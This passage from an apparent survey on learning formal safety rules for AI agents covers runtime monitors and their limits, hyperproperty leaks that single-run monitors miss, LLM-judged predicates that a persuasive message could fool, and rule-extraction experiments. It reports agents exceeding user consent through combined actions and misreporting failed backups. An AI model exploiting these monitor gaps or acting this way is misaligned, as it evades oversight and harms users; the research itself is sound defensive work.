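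The system can also fail to learn the right rule from the data even when the language can express it. In CliffWalking, Kouteili and colleagues trained the system on boards where the cliff was always one row high. The resulting rule restricted where the player could stand in row 0 and ignored the cliff's height. With this rule, the player won only 17 of 50 games on boards with cliffs of up to three rows, but it won all 50 when the system was trained on varied boards. There is also no algorithm that can always decide whether a controller exists that obeys a given TSLf rule whatever the environment does, unless the length of a run has a fixed limit.

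### Safety, liveness and monitors that halt a run

In this literature, "safety" has a technical meaning. A rule is a safety property if every run that violates it contains a point of no return, after which no continuation can repair the violation. Paying a refund to the wrong customer is an example. A rule is a liveness property if every unfinished run can still be continued so as to satisfy it. "Every approved refund is eventually paid" is a liveness property, because the agent can always pay later. In symbols, where P(σ) means that run σ satisfies the rule and τ ≥ σ means that τ continues σ:

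- Safety: if P(σ) is false, then σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that P(τ) is false for every τ ≥ σ′.
- Liveness: for every finite σ, there is some τ ≥ σ such that P(τ) is true.

Every rule about individual runs combines a safety property with a liveness property, an earlier result that Clarkson and Schneider (2009) restate in *Hyperproperties*.

Schneider proved that a monitor that can only halt a run can enforce no properties except safety properties. Such a monitor observes only the steps taken so far. If those steps violate the rule, it can't wait for a later action to correct the violation, because the agent might stop there. It must also reject every bad run after finitely many steps. These two requirements define a safety property.

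For example, Schneider considers a seller who has been paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it. Similarly, a monitor can stop an agent from paying the wrong person but can't make it pay the right one.

Such a monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a resource" is a safety property because a violation is permanent once it happens. But the monitor can't enforce it by halting the program, since time keeps passing after the halt. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, halting does enforce it.

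Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), worked out exactly which rules a halting monitor can enforce if it must stop every violation and leave every compliant run unchanged. These are the safety properties that an agent satisfies by doing nothing and for which a computer can check whether any given finite run complies. The result assumes that the monitor can halt the program before any action takes effect, so it doesn't cover actions the monitor can't prevent, such as the passage of time.

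### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti and colleagues also studied edit automata, monitors that can suppress an agent's actions and insert others. Suppose a rule requires every run with at least one action to eventually include an audit. This is a liveness property, so a halting monitor can't enforce it. An edit automaton can hold back the agent's actions while making it appear to the agent that they have taken effect. If the agent performs the audit, the monitor releases everything it has held back. If the agent never performs the audit, none of the actions take effect. Databases handle transactions similarly.

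This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when it satisfies the rule at infinitely many points, so the monitor repeatedly gets chances to release the actions. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. "The agent eventually closes every file it opens" is not a renewal property, because an agent that always opens another file before closing the last one can close every file eventually and yet always have one open. The monitor could then never release the agent's actions. If every run ends, this problem doesn't arise, and a monitor can in principle enforce any checkable rule that an agent satisfies by doing nothing.

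Holding actions back has a practical limit, because a monitor can't fake the results of some actions. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to have sent it. Language agents make many calls like this, because they choose the next step based on what a tool returns. Holding actions back therefore works better for edits to a draft or a database transaction, whose results the monitor can simulate, than for messages or purchases.

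### Rules about several runs

Suppose a bank requires a lending agent to treat two applicants alike if they differ only in ethnicity. A single refusal doesn't show whether the agent complied, because that depends on what it would have decided for the other applicant. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty. It specifies which sets of runs are acceptable, rather than which individual runs are, as an ordinary rule about traces does.

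Their main example is non-interference, the requirement that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider can observe. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes one version of it in HyperLTL, an extension of temporal logic that can refer to several runs at once:

∀π ∀π′: (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

For any two runs π and π′, if the public inputs l match, the outputs o must match throughout. A counterexample is therefore a pair of runs with matching public inputs and outputs that differ at some point. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a checker can look for such pairs by treating two copies of the system as one larger system and checking an ordinary safety property of it. If any violation can be shown with k runs, k copies are enough.

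Statistical requirements are even harder. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on the mean response time across all runs. No finite set of slow runs proves a violation, because enough fast runs could bring the mean back down. The same is true of a rule that a lending agent must approve two groups of applicants at equal rates overall.

Richer logics also require more computation here. According to Finkbeiner, an algorithm can check any HyperLTL formula against a finite model of a system, but each switch between "for every run" and "for some run" can add another exponential to the computation required. No algorithm can decide, for every HyperLTL formula, whether it is satisfiable. Language agents usually have no finite model to check.

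*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to language agents. In its example, a user lets a scheduling assistant share when the user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose two runs differ only in whether one busy slot is an ordinary meeting or a confidential interview. If the assistant offers different free slots in the two runs, its proposals depend on information it had no permission to use, even though each proposal is acceptable on its own.

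A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't detect any violation of this kind, however capable it is. The rule compares runs, and a single run is always consistent with itself, so any alarm about a single run is false. In an experiment by Pandey and colleagues, nine language models judged the actions in such a pair of runs one by one and approved almost all of them. The same models flagged the problem when they saw the two runs together.

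A monitor for single runs can still prevent the leak by blocking every disclosure once the assistant has read the private reasons, but this also blocks harmless proposals. Pandey and colleagues also mention an older method that enforces non-interference exactly by running a separate copy of the program for each security level. The copy that writes the public output never receives the secret. Comparing runs is less conclusive when an agent chooses its actions partly at random, because two proposals may differ by chance. The monitor then needs many runs and provides only statistical evidence.

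### The vocabulary limit

A rule language can also fail because its predicates leave out a relevant fact. Suppose the predicates are p₁, …, pₙ. Any rule r that tests a single event x has the form

r(x) = f(p₁(x), …, pₙ(x))

for some function f. If a safe event x and an unsafe event y agree on every predicate, then f receives the same inputs and r(x) = r(y). The rule either blocks both events or allows both, so it is wrong about one of them. The same proof applies to two whole traces that agree on every predicate at every step. A more expressive grammar doesn't help, because even a general program gives the same output for the same input.

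Suppose an agent deletes *report.docx* in two runs, using the same command. In both runs the file is in the same folder, is not temporary and has no backup. The user asked for the deletion in one run but only for a summary in the other. If the predicates describe only the command and the file, no rule can allow the deletion in one run and block it in the other.

More counterexamples don't help either, because once the loop has recorded both cases, every candidate rule contradicts one of them. If the loop requires a perfect fit, it stops without a rule. If it tolerates errors, it can only determine which errors the rule makes. For example, if users requested 90 of 100 such deletions, a rule that allows all 100 misses the 10 unsafe ones, and a rule that blocks all 100 raises 90 false alarms.

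The failure is still useful to the developer, because two cases with identical predicate values and opposite labels prove that either a label is wrong or a predicate is missing. Here the missing predicate is "the user asked for this deletion". The developer can add it if the trace includes the user's messages, but must first change what the system records if the trace includes only tool calls. Pandey and colleagues similarly distinguish what a monitor can express from what it can observe. A monitor for single runs can check whether an agent stays within the user's task, but only if it has some record of what the user wanted.

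Even when a rule language includes the predicate a rule needs, that predicate may not cover every case. Schneider discusses the rule that a program must not send messages after it reads a file. The predicate "send" must cover every way to send a message, and there may be many, some hidden deep in the system. For a language agent, these could include a web request or a comment on a shared document. Rules for controllers have a related problem, since a low-degree polynomial may not fit the boundary of the safe region.

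### Harm, consent and deception

Consent is the easiest of these concepts to turn into predicates, because people often express it in a form that a system can record, such as approving a certain recipient or later withdrawing permission. It is harder to decide whether "clean up my desktop" includes permission to delete a draft thesis. A user who consents to each of several actions may also not have consented to their combined effect. In 22 of 60 runs, Pandey and colleagues observed an agent take actions that were individually permitted but together exceeded the user's consent. A guard that checked only whether the actions fitted the user's task made no measurable difference, but one that considered the actions in combination eliminated the problem.

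Harm depends on consequences that a trace may not contain. The same command may delete a test database or the only copy of a hospital's records, and the damage may appear weeks later. On a common view, an action harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so identifying harm requires comparing the actual run with one that never happened. Engineers usually replace harm with something measurable, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians or a ban on deleting production data. A synthesizer can work with these substitutes, but its rule then guarantees only that the substitute is satisfied, not that no one is harmed.

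Deception depends on what the speaker believes and what it wants the listener to believe. An agent that says a backup succeeded when it failed may be lying or may have misread the tool's output, and the trace can be the same in both cases. A rule can check something narrower, such as whether the agent reported success when the last recorded status was "failed". Such a rule is useful, but it also catches honest mistakes and misses true but misleading statements.

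### Letting a model evaluate the predicates

One response is to let a language model decide whether a predicate such as "the user agreed to this" is true, and leave the rest of the rule symbolic. The survey *SoK* describes TemporalGuard, a system of this general kind that converts the messages in a conversation into yes-or-no propositions and checks temporal rules about them. This can get around the vocabulary limit in the *report.docx* example, but only if the trace contains the user's request, because a learned predicate can't recover information that the trace lacks.

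One objection to learned predicates is that they only move the unexplained judgment inside the predicate. In the extreme case, the whole rule is "block the action if it is harmful", with a neural network classifying actions as harmful or not. Anyone can read this rule, but it is no easier to audit than the network. The part of a rule outside the predicate may still be correct, but any proof about it holds only if the predicate's outputs are right.

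Splitting the judgment into separate predicates can still help. "Did the user ask to delete this file?" is a narrower question than "Is this action safe?", so people can label examples and measure how often the model is wrong. When the rule fails, an auditor can see which predicate gave the wrong answer. The logic around the predicates also stays fixed, so a persuasive message can't remove the requirement for an approval, though it may cause the model to detect an approval that was never given. These advantages depend on the predicates being more specific than the original question and having answers that people can check.

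Errors also accumulate over long runs. If a model misjudges a predicate at 2% of events and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 events is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Temporal rules can make the effect of one error permanent. Under the rule (¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay, a single false detection of approval allows every later payment in that run. A developer can limit the damage by requiring a separate approval for each payment, or by having the user approve with a button click, which ordinary code can check.

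## Experiments in which the correct rule is known

The proofs establish when a loop can find a correct rule, but not how often a real synthesizer finds one. To measure that, researchers pick a rule, hide it from the synthesizer and use it to answer all of the synthesizer's questions, so the checker makes no mistakes. For finite automata and LTLf, a program can also decide whether the final rule is equivalent to the hidden one, so researchers can tell whether the synthesizer succeeded. A score on labelled traces is harder to interpret, because the traces may be incomplete or wrongly labelled.

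### Language models that infer regular expressions

Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, hid regular expressions, patterns that describe sets of strings, from language models. In (ab)\*, the star means "repeat any number of times", so the pattern matches "ab", "abab" and the empty string. If each letter stands for an event, a string is a trace and the expression is a rule about the order of events. Stars can be nested, as in (a\*b)\*, which has nesting depth 2. Nesting depth predicted the models' failures better than the number of states in the hidden expression's automaton did.

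The simple targets use only the letters a, b and c, with sequence, choice and repetition. The extended targets use letters, digits and "#", and add operators such as "and", "not" and counted repetition. Each target needs between three and nine states.

After each proposal, the teacher (the checker in this loop) converts the candidate and the target into finite automata. From these it builds two more, one for the strings that only the target accepts and one for the strings that only the candidate accepts. Any string that either one accepts is a counterexample, and if there are none, the candidate is correct. The teacher follows different paths through the two automata so that the counterexamples cover different mistakes.

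Many of these strings show the same mistake, so the teacher clusters them. It merges characters that lead to the same next state into one symbol. For example, S[0-9]#run stands for the ten strings from S0#run to S9#run, all of which the candidate gets wrong in the same way.

The full system adds two steps, reflection and repair. In reflection, the model receives its last expression, the reasons it gave for proposing it and the new counterexamples, and explains what went wrong before it tries again. In repair, a program tests whether the new expression is valid and fits every case so far. If not, the model receives the errors and tries again, up to three attempts per round. Language models don't treat past counterexamples as hard constraints, and repair only partly makes up for this, because after three failures the loop continues with the best attempt.

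With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, every version solved all the targets without stars. On the simple targets with four nested stars, the model succeeded in 3.2% of runs with only random labelled strings, 23.8% with clustered counterexamples, and 38.1% with the full system. On the hardest extended targets, which have two nested stars, the corresponding rates were 38.9%, 68.5% and 74.1%. The comparison is reasonably fair in the amount of data allowed, since the model could receive up to 3,000 random strings, or up to 250 counterexamples in each of at most 12 rounds.

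Liu and colleagues also removed one component at a time, with one run per target:

| Version | Simple, depth 1 | Simple, depth 2 | Simple, depth 3 | Extended, depth 1 | Extended, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings only | 52.4% | 14.3% | 19.0% | 66.7% | 38.9% |
| Clustered counterexamples only | 85.7% | 71.4% | 61.9% | 71.4% | 55.6% |
| Full system | 100% | 85.7% | 76.2% | 81.0% | 77.8% |
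| Full system without clustering | 90.5% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 76.2% | 61.1% |
| Full system without repair | 85.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
| Full system without reflection | 95.2% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 85.7% | 88.9% |
| Full system without a preference for short expressions | 100% | 85.7% | 71.4% | 76.2% | 83.3% |

Each figure comes from about 20 runs, so a gap of five percentage points is a single run. Clustering made the largest difference. Repair helped on the simple targets. The evidence for reflection is weak, because on the extended targets the system did slightly better without it. Repair also gives the model more guesses, because the teacher checks every attempt. But the extra guesses alone probably don't explain the gain from repair, since a version that generated ten expressions per round and kept the best did no better than one that generated a single expression.

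The choice of language model mattered at least as much. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 85.7% of the simple targets with four nested stars when using the full system. With three nested stars, it gained much less from the counterexamples than gpt-oss-120b did. GPT-5.4 rose from 75.0% with random strings alone to 85.7% with the full system, while gpt-oss-120b rose from 19.0% to 76.2%.

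Angluin's 1987 automaton learner is more reliable than any of these systems. Given the same teacher and the ability to ask whether individual strings match, it would identify every target here with at most nine proposals. But it returns an automaton, and converting that into a regular expression can produce a very long expression. A language model might be better at writing a short expression that people can read. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, because they counted any equivalent expression as a success. They capped the length at 60 characters for simple targets and 150 for extended ones, but a correct expression of 150 characters could still be very hard to audit.

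### Version spaces and distinguishing traces

The teacher in that study has to compare whole rules, which few users could do. A learner can avoid such questions by keeping track of the version space, which is the set of all rules in the language that agree with the examples so far. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) introduced this method for a program that learned rules about chemical spectroscopy. In the file-deletion example, the version space shrank from eight rules to four and then to two.

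A learner doesn't always have to store the whole set. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains that the most general and most specific members determine all the others. After the recorded accident, the most general rule was the empty one, which blocks everything, and the most specific was "deletes, not temporary, not backed up". The other six rules lie between these two. The first safe deletion then changed the most general rule to "not temporary".

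The learner can shrink the version space by finding a distinguishing trace, which one surviving rule allows and another forbids. Either label from the teacher shows that one of the two rules is wrong. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, used such traces to find out what a user wants from a simulated robot. In one example, the user asks for one red item from a certain square and demonstrates the task once. The system considers four readings of the request, including "one item of any color" and "every red item". It then shows the robot taking a green item, which the user rejects, and taking one of two red items, which the user accepts, leaving only the intended reading. Most tasks took fewer than four such questions, but the system generates a limited number of candidates at the start, which may not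 include the right one.

### A learner that needs only labels and plain answers

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) avoids this problem by listing every LTLf formula up to a chosen size that fits the labels so far. The learner takes the smallest as its current hypothesis and compares it with the other formulas one at a time. For each pair, it looks for a trace on which the two formulas differ, first in a pool of up to 5,000 short traces and then by a systematic search. For instance, if nothing happens at the first step and b happens at the second, "eventually b" is true but "a until b" is false. The teacher labels the trace, and the learner deletes every formula that doesn't fit the label. If the search proves that no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner discards the one that isn't the hypothesis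 without asking the teacher.

The paper's main example is a robot that picks up and delivers objects. The user wants every pickup to be followed later by a delivery, with no other pickup in between:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

Here X is the "next" operator. The user starts by accepting a run in which a pickup comes before a delivery and rejecting one in which both happen at the same step. The learner asks whether something required is missing, and the user answers that the robot should deliver the object after picking it up. The learner turns this answer into the hint G(pickup → F deliver) and first searches the formulas consistent with it.

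Later, the hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires a later delivery after each pickup but allows other pickups before it. The learner compares this with the correct formula and finds the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver", which the hypothesis allows. The user rejects the trace, so the correct formula becomes the hypothesis. The learner stops when it can't distinguish any remaining formula from this one. It needs 16 labels in total, compared with 20 without the hint.

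Roy and Huang prove that this procedure finds a formula equivalent to the target if the target is in the searched set H and the search finds a distinguishing trace whenever one exists. Beyond the initial sample, it needs at most

|H/≡| − 1

labels, where |H/≡| is the number of formulas in H when equivalent ones count as one. The proof applies the elimination argument for finite languages to groups of equivalent formulas. At the end, everything left is equivalent to the hypothesis, and the target is among what is left. The learner thus establishes for itself what an equivalence query would have told it.

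A second theorem covers agents in a known environment, where the teacher receives only traces that can occur. The learned formula agrees with the target on those traces, but not necessarily on others. In a taxi simulation, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger and later deliver them" are indistinguishable, because every delivery requires a pickup. A rule learned this way may therefore become wrong if the environment changes.

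### Comparing all rivals or only three

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 targets, using a program as the teacher. Twenty targets used three predicates and allowed any sequence of events, and the other 16 came from four simulated environments. The learner ran five times on each target, and when it compared every rival, it found an equivalent formula in all 180 runs. After an initial sample of ten traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels for the unrestricted targets and 2.5 for those from the environments.

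These numbers are far below the worst case. For the largest targets, the learner generated up to 5.1 million formulas but needed 20.9 labels on average, including the first ten. A learner that halved 5.1 million candidates with each label would need about 22 labels to narrow them to one.

Comparing only the three highest-ranked rivals in each round made the learner much less reliable. It stopped when none of the three yielded a distinguishing trace, even if a lower-ranked rival would have. Depending on how it ranked the rivals, it succeeded in 64 to 100 of the 100 unrestricted runs and in 40 to 64 of the 80 environment runs. Ranking the most similar rivals first worked worst on the unrestricted targets, because the top three were often the current hypothesis written in other ways. The shortcut saved fewer than four labels per run on average.

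Random testing didn't reliably catch the resulting errors. Roy and Huang's third theorem, a version of Angluin's sampling bound for a single, fixed hypothesis, implies that after 60 random tests without a disagreement, the error rate is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. On unrestricted traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the environments, 60 tests exposed 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed only 21. The undetected formulas were wrong on at most about 0.2% of random runs, which is within the theorem's bound, because an agent that acts at random rarely reaches the situations that matter, as with the wall in Aguilar Martín's experiment.

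### Small targets and given predicates

The largest formulas in Roy and Huang's tests have seven parts, counting each operator and each predicate (negated or not) as one. Some useful safety rules are no larger. For example, the payment rule (¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay has six parts, so the small size of the target formulas does not by itself make the tests irrelevant.

A bigger obstacle is the number of predicates. Three predicates allow 2³ = 8 different events at each step, while the 24 predicates in AutoSpec's largest language allow about 16.8 million. Listing formulas also takes a lot of computation, even with three predicates. When Roy and Huang raised the size limit from eight parts to nine, one run generated 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 GB of memory. The experimenters also helped the learner by setting the limit at one more than the target's true size, which a real user might not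 know.

Both studies also build each target rule from the same symbols that the learner may use, so the vocabulary limit can't arise, although it can for real rules about consent or harm. Liu and colleagues' teacher constructs its counterexamples from the target rule, but anyone who already had a correct safety rule in that form wouldn't need to learn one. Liu and colleagues note that a teacher could use test cases or known constraints instead, but they didn't try this.

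### Teachers who make mistakes

Neither study tests a teacher who gives wrong labels. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and human users to future work, but they do test wrong hints. Wrong hints did no harm when they affected only the order in which the learner compared rivals. When the learner used them to restrict its search, it succeeded in only 54% to 74% of runs, even though it compared every rival in the restricted set. Restricting the search with correct hints reduced the number of labels by at most 16%, so it seems safer to use hints only for ordering.

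Wrong labels are likely to do more damage, because a single one eliminates the correct rule. If a person mislabels 5% of traces and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 16 labels is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

*L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on mistaken answers. Its teacher was a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. A simulated robot had to avoid lava, reach a charging station, and dry off before charging if it got wet. The model judged individual sequences of tiles from a written description of the task, while a second procedure inferred further labels from two demonstrations. When the description didn't cover a case, the model often reasoned that it was unsure but answered anyway. Allowing it to reply "unsure" clearly improved the learned automata.

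Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also found that a learner that asked only about distinguishing traces did at least as well as Angluin's algorithm. They suggest that many of the algorithm's questions do little to identify the correct small automaton, so a wrong answer adds unnecessary states to the result.

The pattern of the errors matters too. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* found that the algorithm works well with random errors but poorly with systematic ones. People's mistakes may well be systematic, since a reviewer who misunderstands what a command does will probably mislabel it every time.

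Even correct labels can mislead if the recorded traces are wrong. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) altered some values in traces from known LTLf rules, as a faulty sensor might. One rule required the air conditioning to be on at the step after a room was hot and occupied. None of three learning methods recovered this rule under any of four kinds of corruption. Their own method, which allows for such faults, inferred in three of the four cases that the room is occupied whenever the air conditioning is on. This reverses the requirement, and a system that never turned on the air conditioning would satisfy the inferred rule.

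In another test, the rule "x never happens" became "x doesn't happen at the first step", which would make a very poor safety rule. The corruption may not be the only cause, because the methods looked for the shortest formula within an error allowance of 14% to 25%, which favors overly simple rules. Fahim and colleagues report no comparison with uncorrupted traces.

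## Experiments that extract rules from trained networks

In the experiments with a hidden rule, the teacher had the rule in symbolic form. A trained network can take the teacher's place, because a learner can run it on any input and record its decision. The learner then looks for a rule that reproduces those decisions, even if the network learned something its designers didn't intend. Researchers judge the extracted rule by its fidelity, by the reward it earns when it acts in the network's place, or both.

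### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, after each symbol. At the end of the sequence, a classifier turns the hidden state into "accept" or "reject". If the symbols stand for events, such a network is a learned rule about traces. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) used Angluin's 1987 algorithm to turn these networks into finite automata.

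Membership queries are easy, since running the network on a sequence gives the answer. An equivalence query is much harder, because it asks whether an automaton and the network agree on infinitely many sequences. Weiss and colleagues compare the automaton with a coarse abstraction of the network instead. The abstraction divides the space of hidden states into regions and treats each region as a single state. It starts with one region. A program then follows the same sequences through both, shortest first, and notes which automaton state goes with which region. It looks for two kinds of conflict:

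- The automaton and the network classify a sequence differently. The sequence is a counterexample, and the program returns it to the learner.
- Two sequences reach the same region but different automaton states. The algorithm never proposes an automaton with redundant states, so some continuation leads the automaton to accept one sequence and reject the other. The program adds this continuation to both sequences and runs them through the network. If the network and the automaton disagree on either one, that sequence is a counterexample. If they agree on both, the region is too coarse, and the program splits it.

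Every counterexample is genuine, because the program checks it against the real network. But the automaton and the abstraction can agree while both differ from the network, so the search may stop too early. In 54 tests on networks trained on random automata, the method recovered exactly the intended language 36 times, and in one case it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

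The method worked well when the network had learned a simple rule. It usually extracted automata of 10 or 11 states from networks trained on ten-state automata with three symbols, and these agreed with the network on about 99.9% of random sequences of length 1,000. An older method that divides each dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals often produced over 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

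The abstraction also found counterexamples that random testing missed. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognize balanced parentheses, and each counterexample taught the learner one more level of nesting. The learner reached depth 8 within 400 seconds with the abstraction, but only depth 2 or 3 with random strings, because random strings are rarely balanced.

The largest task was recognizing simple email addresses over a 38-character alphabet. The network made no errors on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, yet within seconds the method produced "25.net", which the network accepted even though it has no @ sign. The method could not extract a usable automaton, however. The last complete automaton it proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training set. Counterexamples can therefore expose a badly trained network even when no short rule describes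 it.

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) applied the method to small one-layer transformers. A transformer has no hidden state it passes from symbol to symbol, so they used the activations just before the output layer instead. For most of the languages the transformers learned well, the method recovered the target automaton every time.

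Two of their results show how an extracted rule can mislead. On parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, the method returned the correct automaton for two of three transformers, but the transformers followed this rule only on short strings. Near the end of strings of length 100, the extracted automata predicted the transformers' outputs only about half the time. An auditor who read the automaton would have approved a correct rule that the network didn't follow.

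The second result is that transformers trained only on acceptable strings, which consisted entirely of ones, failed to learn that a zero makes a string permanently unacceptable. The extracted automata reproduced the transformers' outputs perfectly, including this mistake. Violations of a safety property are also permanent, so a network trained only on safe runs may never learn what a violation is.

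Recent work extends the method to other kinds of input but not to much more complex behavior. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) handle very large or infinite alphabets, such as numerical readings, in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They compared their method with earlier ones on the Tomita grammars, seven standard languages whose automata have at most five states. *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (2026) points out that an ordinary automaton can need an enormous number of states to represent a pattern that a richer notation expresses briefly.

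### Decision trees from neural policies

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy. The tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as "Is the pole leaning to the right?"

VIPER fits a decision tree to the actions of a trained network. In the first round, it records the states the network visits and the network's action in each. A tree trained only on these examples makes small mistakes, which lead to states that the network never visited and for which the tree has no examples. In later rounds, VIPER therefore lets the tree act, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reaches, adds these examples to the data and trains a new tree. For the video game Pong, it did this 80 times.

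VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake is costly. The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the future reward if the network acts from s onward, and Q(s, a) is the future reward if the first action is a and the network acts after that. When a pole is upright, a wrong push costs almost nothing, so the weight is close to zero. When the pole is about to fall, a wrong push forfeits all later reward. VIPER samples training examples in proportion to these weights.

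Bastani and colleagues prove that judging policies only by how often they disagree with the network can favor the wrong one. In one version of their example, the network walks left along a corridor and turns off at a junction to collect a reward of 300. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network on 99 of its 100 moves but misses the junction and earns nothing. One that always goes right disagrees on 99 moves but reaches a different reward of 299.5.

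They judged the extracted trees mainly by reward:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong (one paddle and a wall) | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three rewards are the maximum possible. A tree trained without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, about ten times as many as a tree trained with VIPER.

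For toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the tree never loses. The tree had played perfectly in simulation, but a solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The extraction had introduced this fault, since the original network did not fail in the same case. The researchers fixed it by hand, doing the synthesizer's part in a round of counterexample-guided refinement. They added one node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that region, and the solver then proved that the modified tree never loses.

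The other proofs covered less. For cart-pole, the solver used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that the pole stays up for ten time steps. For Atari Pong there was no model of the game, so Bastani and colleagues could only calculate how far a state can change before the tree chooses a different action. This calculation doesn't establish that the tree's action is good. They verified nothing about the half-cheetah tree.

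More recent work focuses on tree size. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, note that extracted trees are often too large for people to understand reliably. They simplify a tree one edit at a time, rerun the policy and keep the edit only if a statistical test indicates that performance hasn't dropped unacceptably. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) points out that a small tree can perform poorly if it uses its few nodes to imitate a complicated policy, and that searching directly for a good small tree can work much better than VIPER.

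Better predicates can also raise fidelity. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) extracted trees from the policies of five simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a 20 × 20 grid for targets. Trees that used the drones' raw observations had a fidelity of 78.2%. With hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, fidelity rose to 97.9% at the same depth. Each drone's tree still had about 1,800 decision nodes. For auditing, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions, but anyone who reads only these subtrees has to trust that the rest of the tree contains no other danger.

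### Short programs that drive a car

A program can combine sensor readings over time, which a plain decision tree can't do unless someone supplies the combination as a feature. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) synthesized programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Their language includes arithmetic and operations that retrieve an earlier sensor reading or combine recent ones, for example by adding them up. The full language allows far too many programs to search, so they supplied a sketch, which limits the search to "if" statements that choose between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard formula that computes an action from the current error, the sum of recent errors and the error's rate of change.

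One synthesized program controls the accelerator. In simplified notation, it reads

if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001 then PID(RPM, 0.44) else PID(RPM, 0.40)

TrackPos is the car's distance from the center line, and RPM is the engine speed. The program sets a higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the center. It uses only two of the 29 available sensors. Each controller also contains three constants (3.97, 0.01 and 48.79), which are harder to interpret than the condition.

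The search begins with a trained neural policy and a simple program that roughly imitates it. It lists programs with a similar structure, tunes their constants and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's. It then runs this program for a lap, records what the network would have done in each situation and adds these examples to the data, much as VIPER does. The search stops when the reward no longer improves.

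On the easier of two tracks, the program took 61.6 seconds per lap, compared with 54.3 for the network, and earned about 3% less reward. On the harder track, it took 158.9 seconds, compared with 109.7 for the network, and earned 23% less. Without the network as a guide, the search produced a much slower program for the easier track and none that could finish the harder one. The search failed on both tracks without the added examples.

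The programs finished four tracks that weren't used in training, and the networks crashed on all four. The programs' form may not be the only reason. These programs also ignore most of the sensors, and *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) finds that giving an agent less information can help it generalize.

Verma and colleagues also proved that the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next if the engine speed has been nearly constant, and that the program's outputs stay within fixed bounds. They concede that the bounds are not very useful here, because the simulator already limits the actions more tightly. Neither proof shows that the car stays on the track.

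The follow-up system, PROPEL, is designed to reduce the reward lost in extraction (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*). It starts with a program and adds a neural network that corrects the program's actions. It then trains the network to increase the reward, synthesizes a new program that imitates the program and network together, and repeats. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and the share of 25 training runs that ended in a crash. NDPS is the 2018 search method.

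| Controller | G-Track | Aalborg | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hand-written program | 312.9 (0%) | 244.2 (0%) | 402.9 (0%) |
| Neural network | 78.8 (24%) | 101.1 (40%) | no median lap (92%) |
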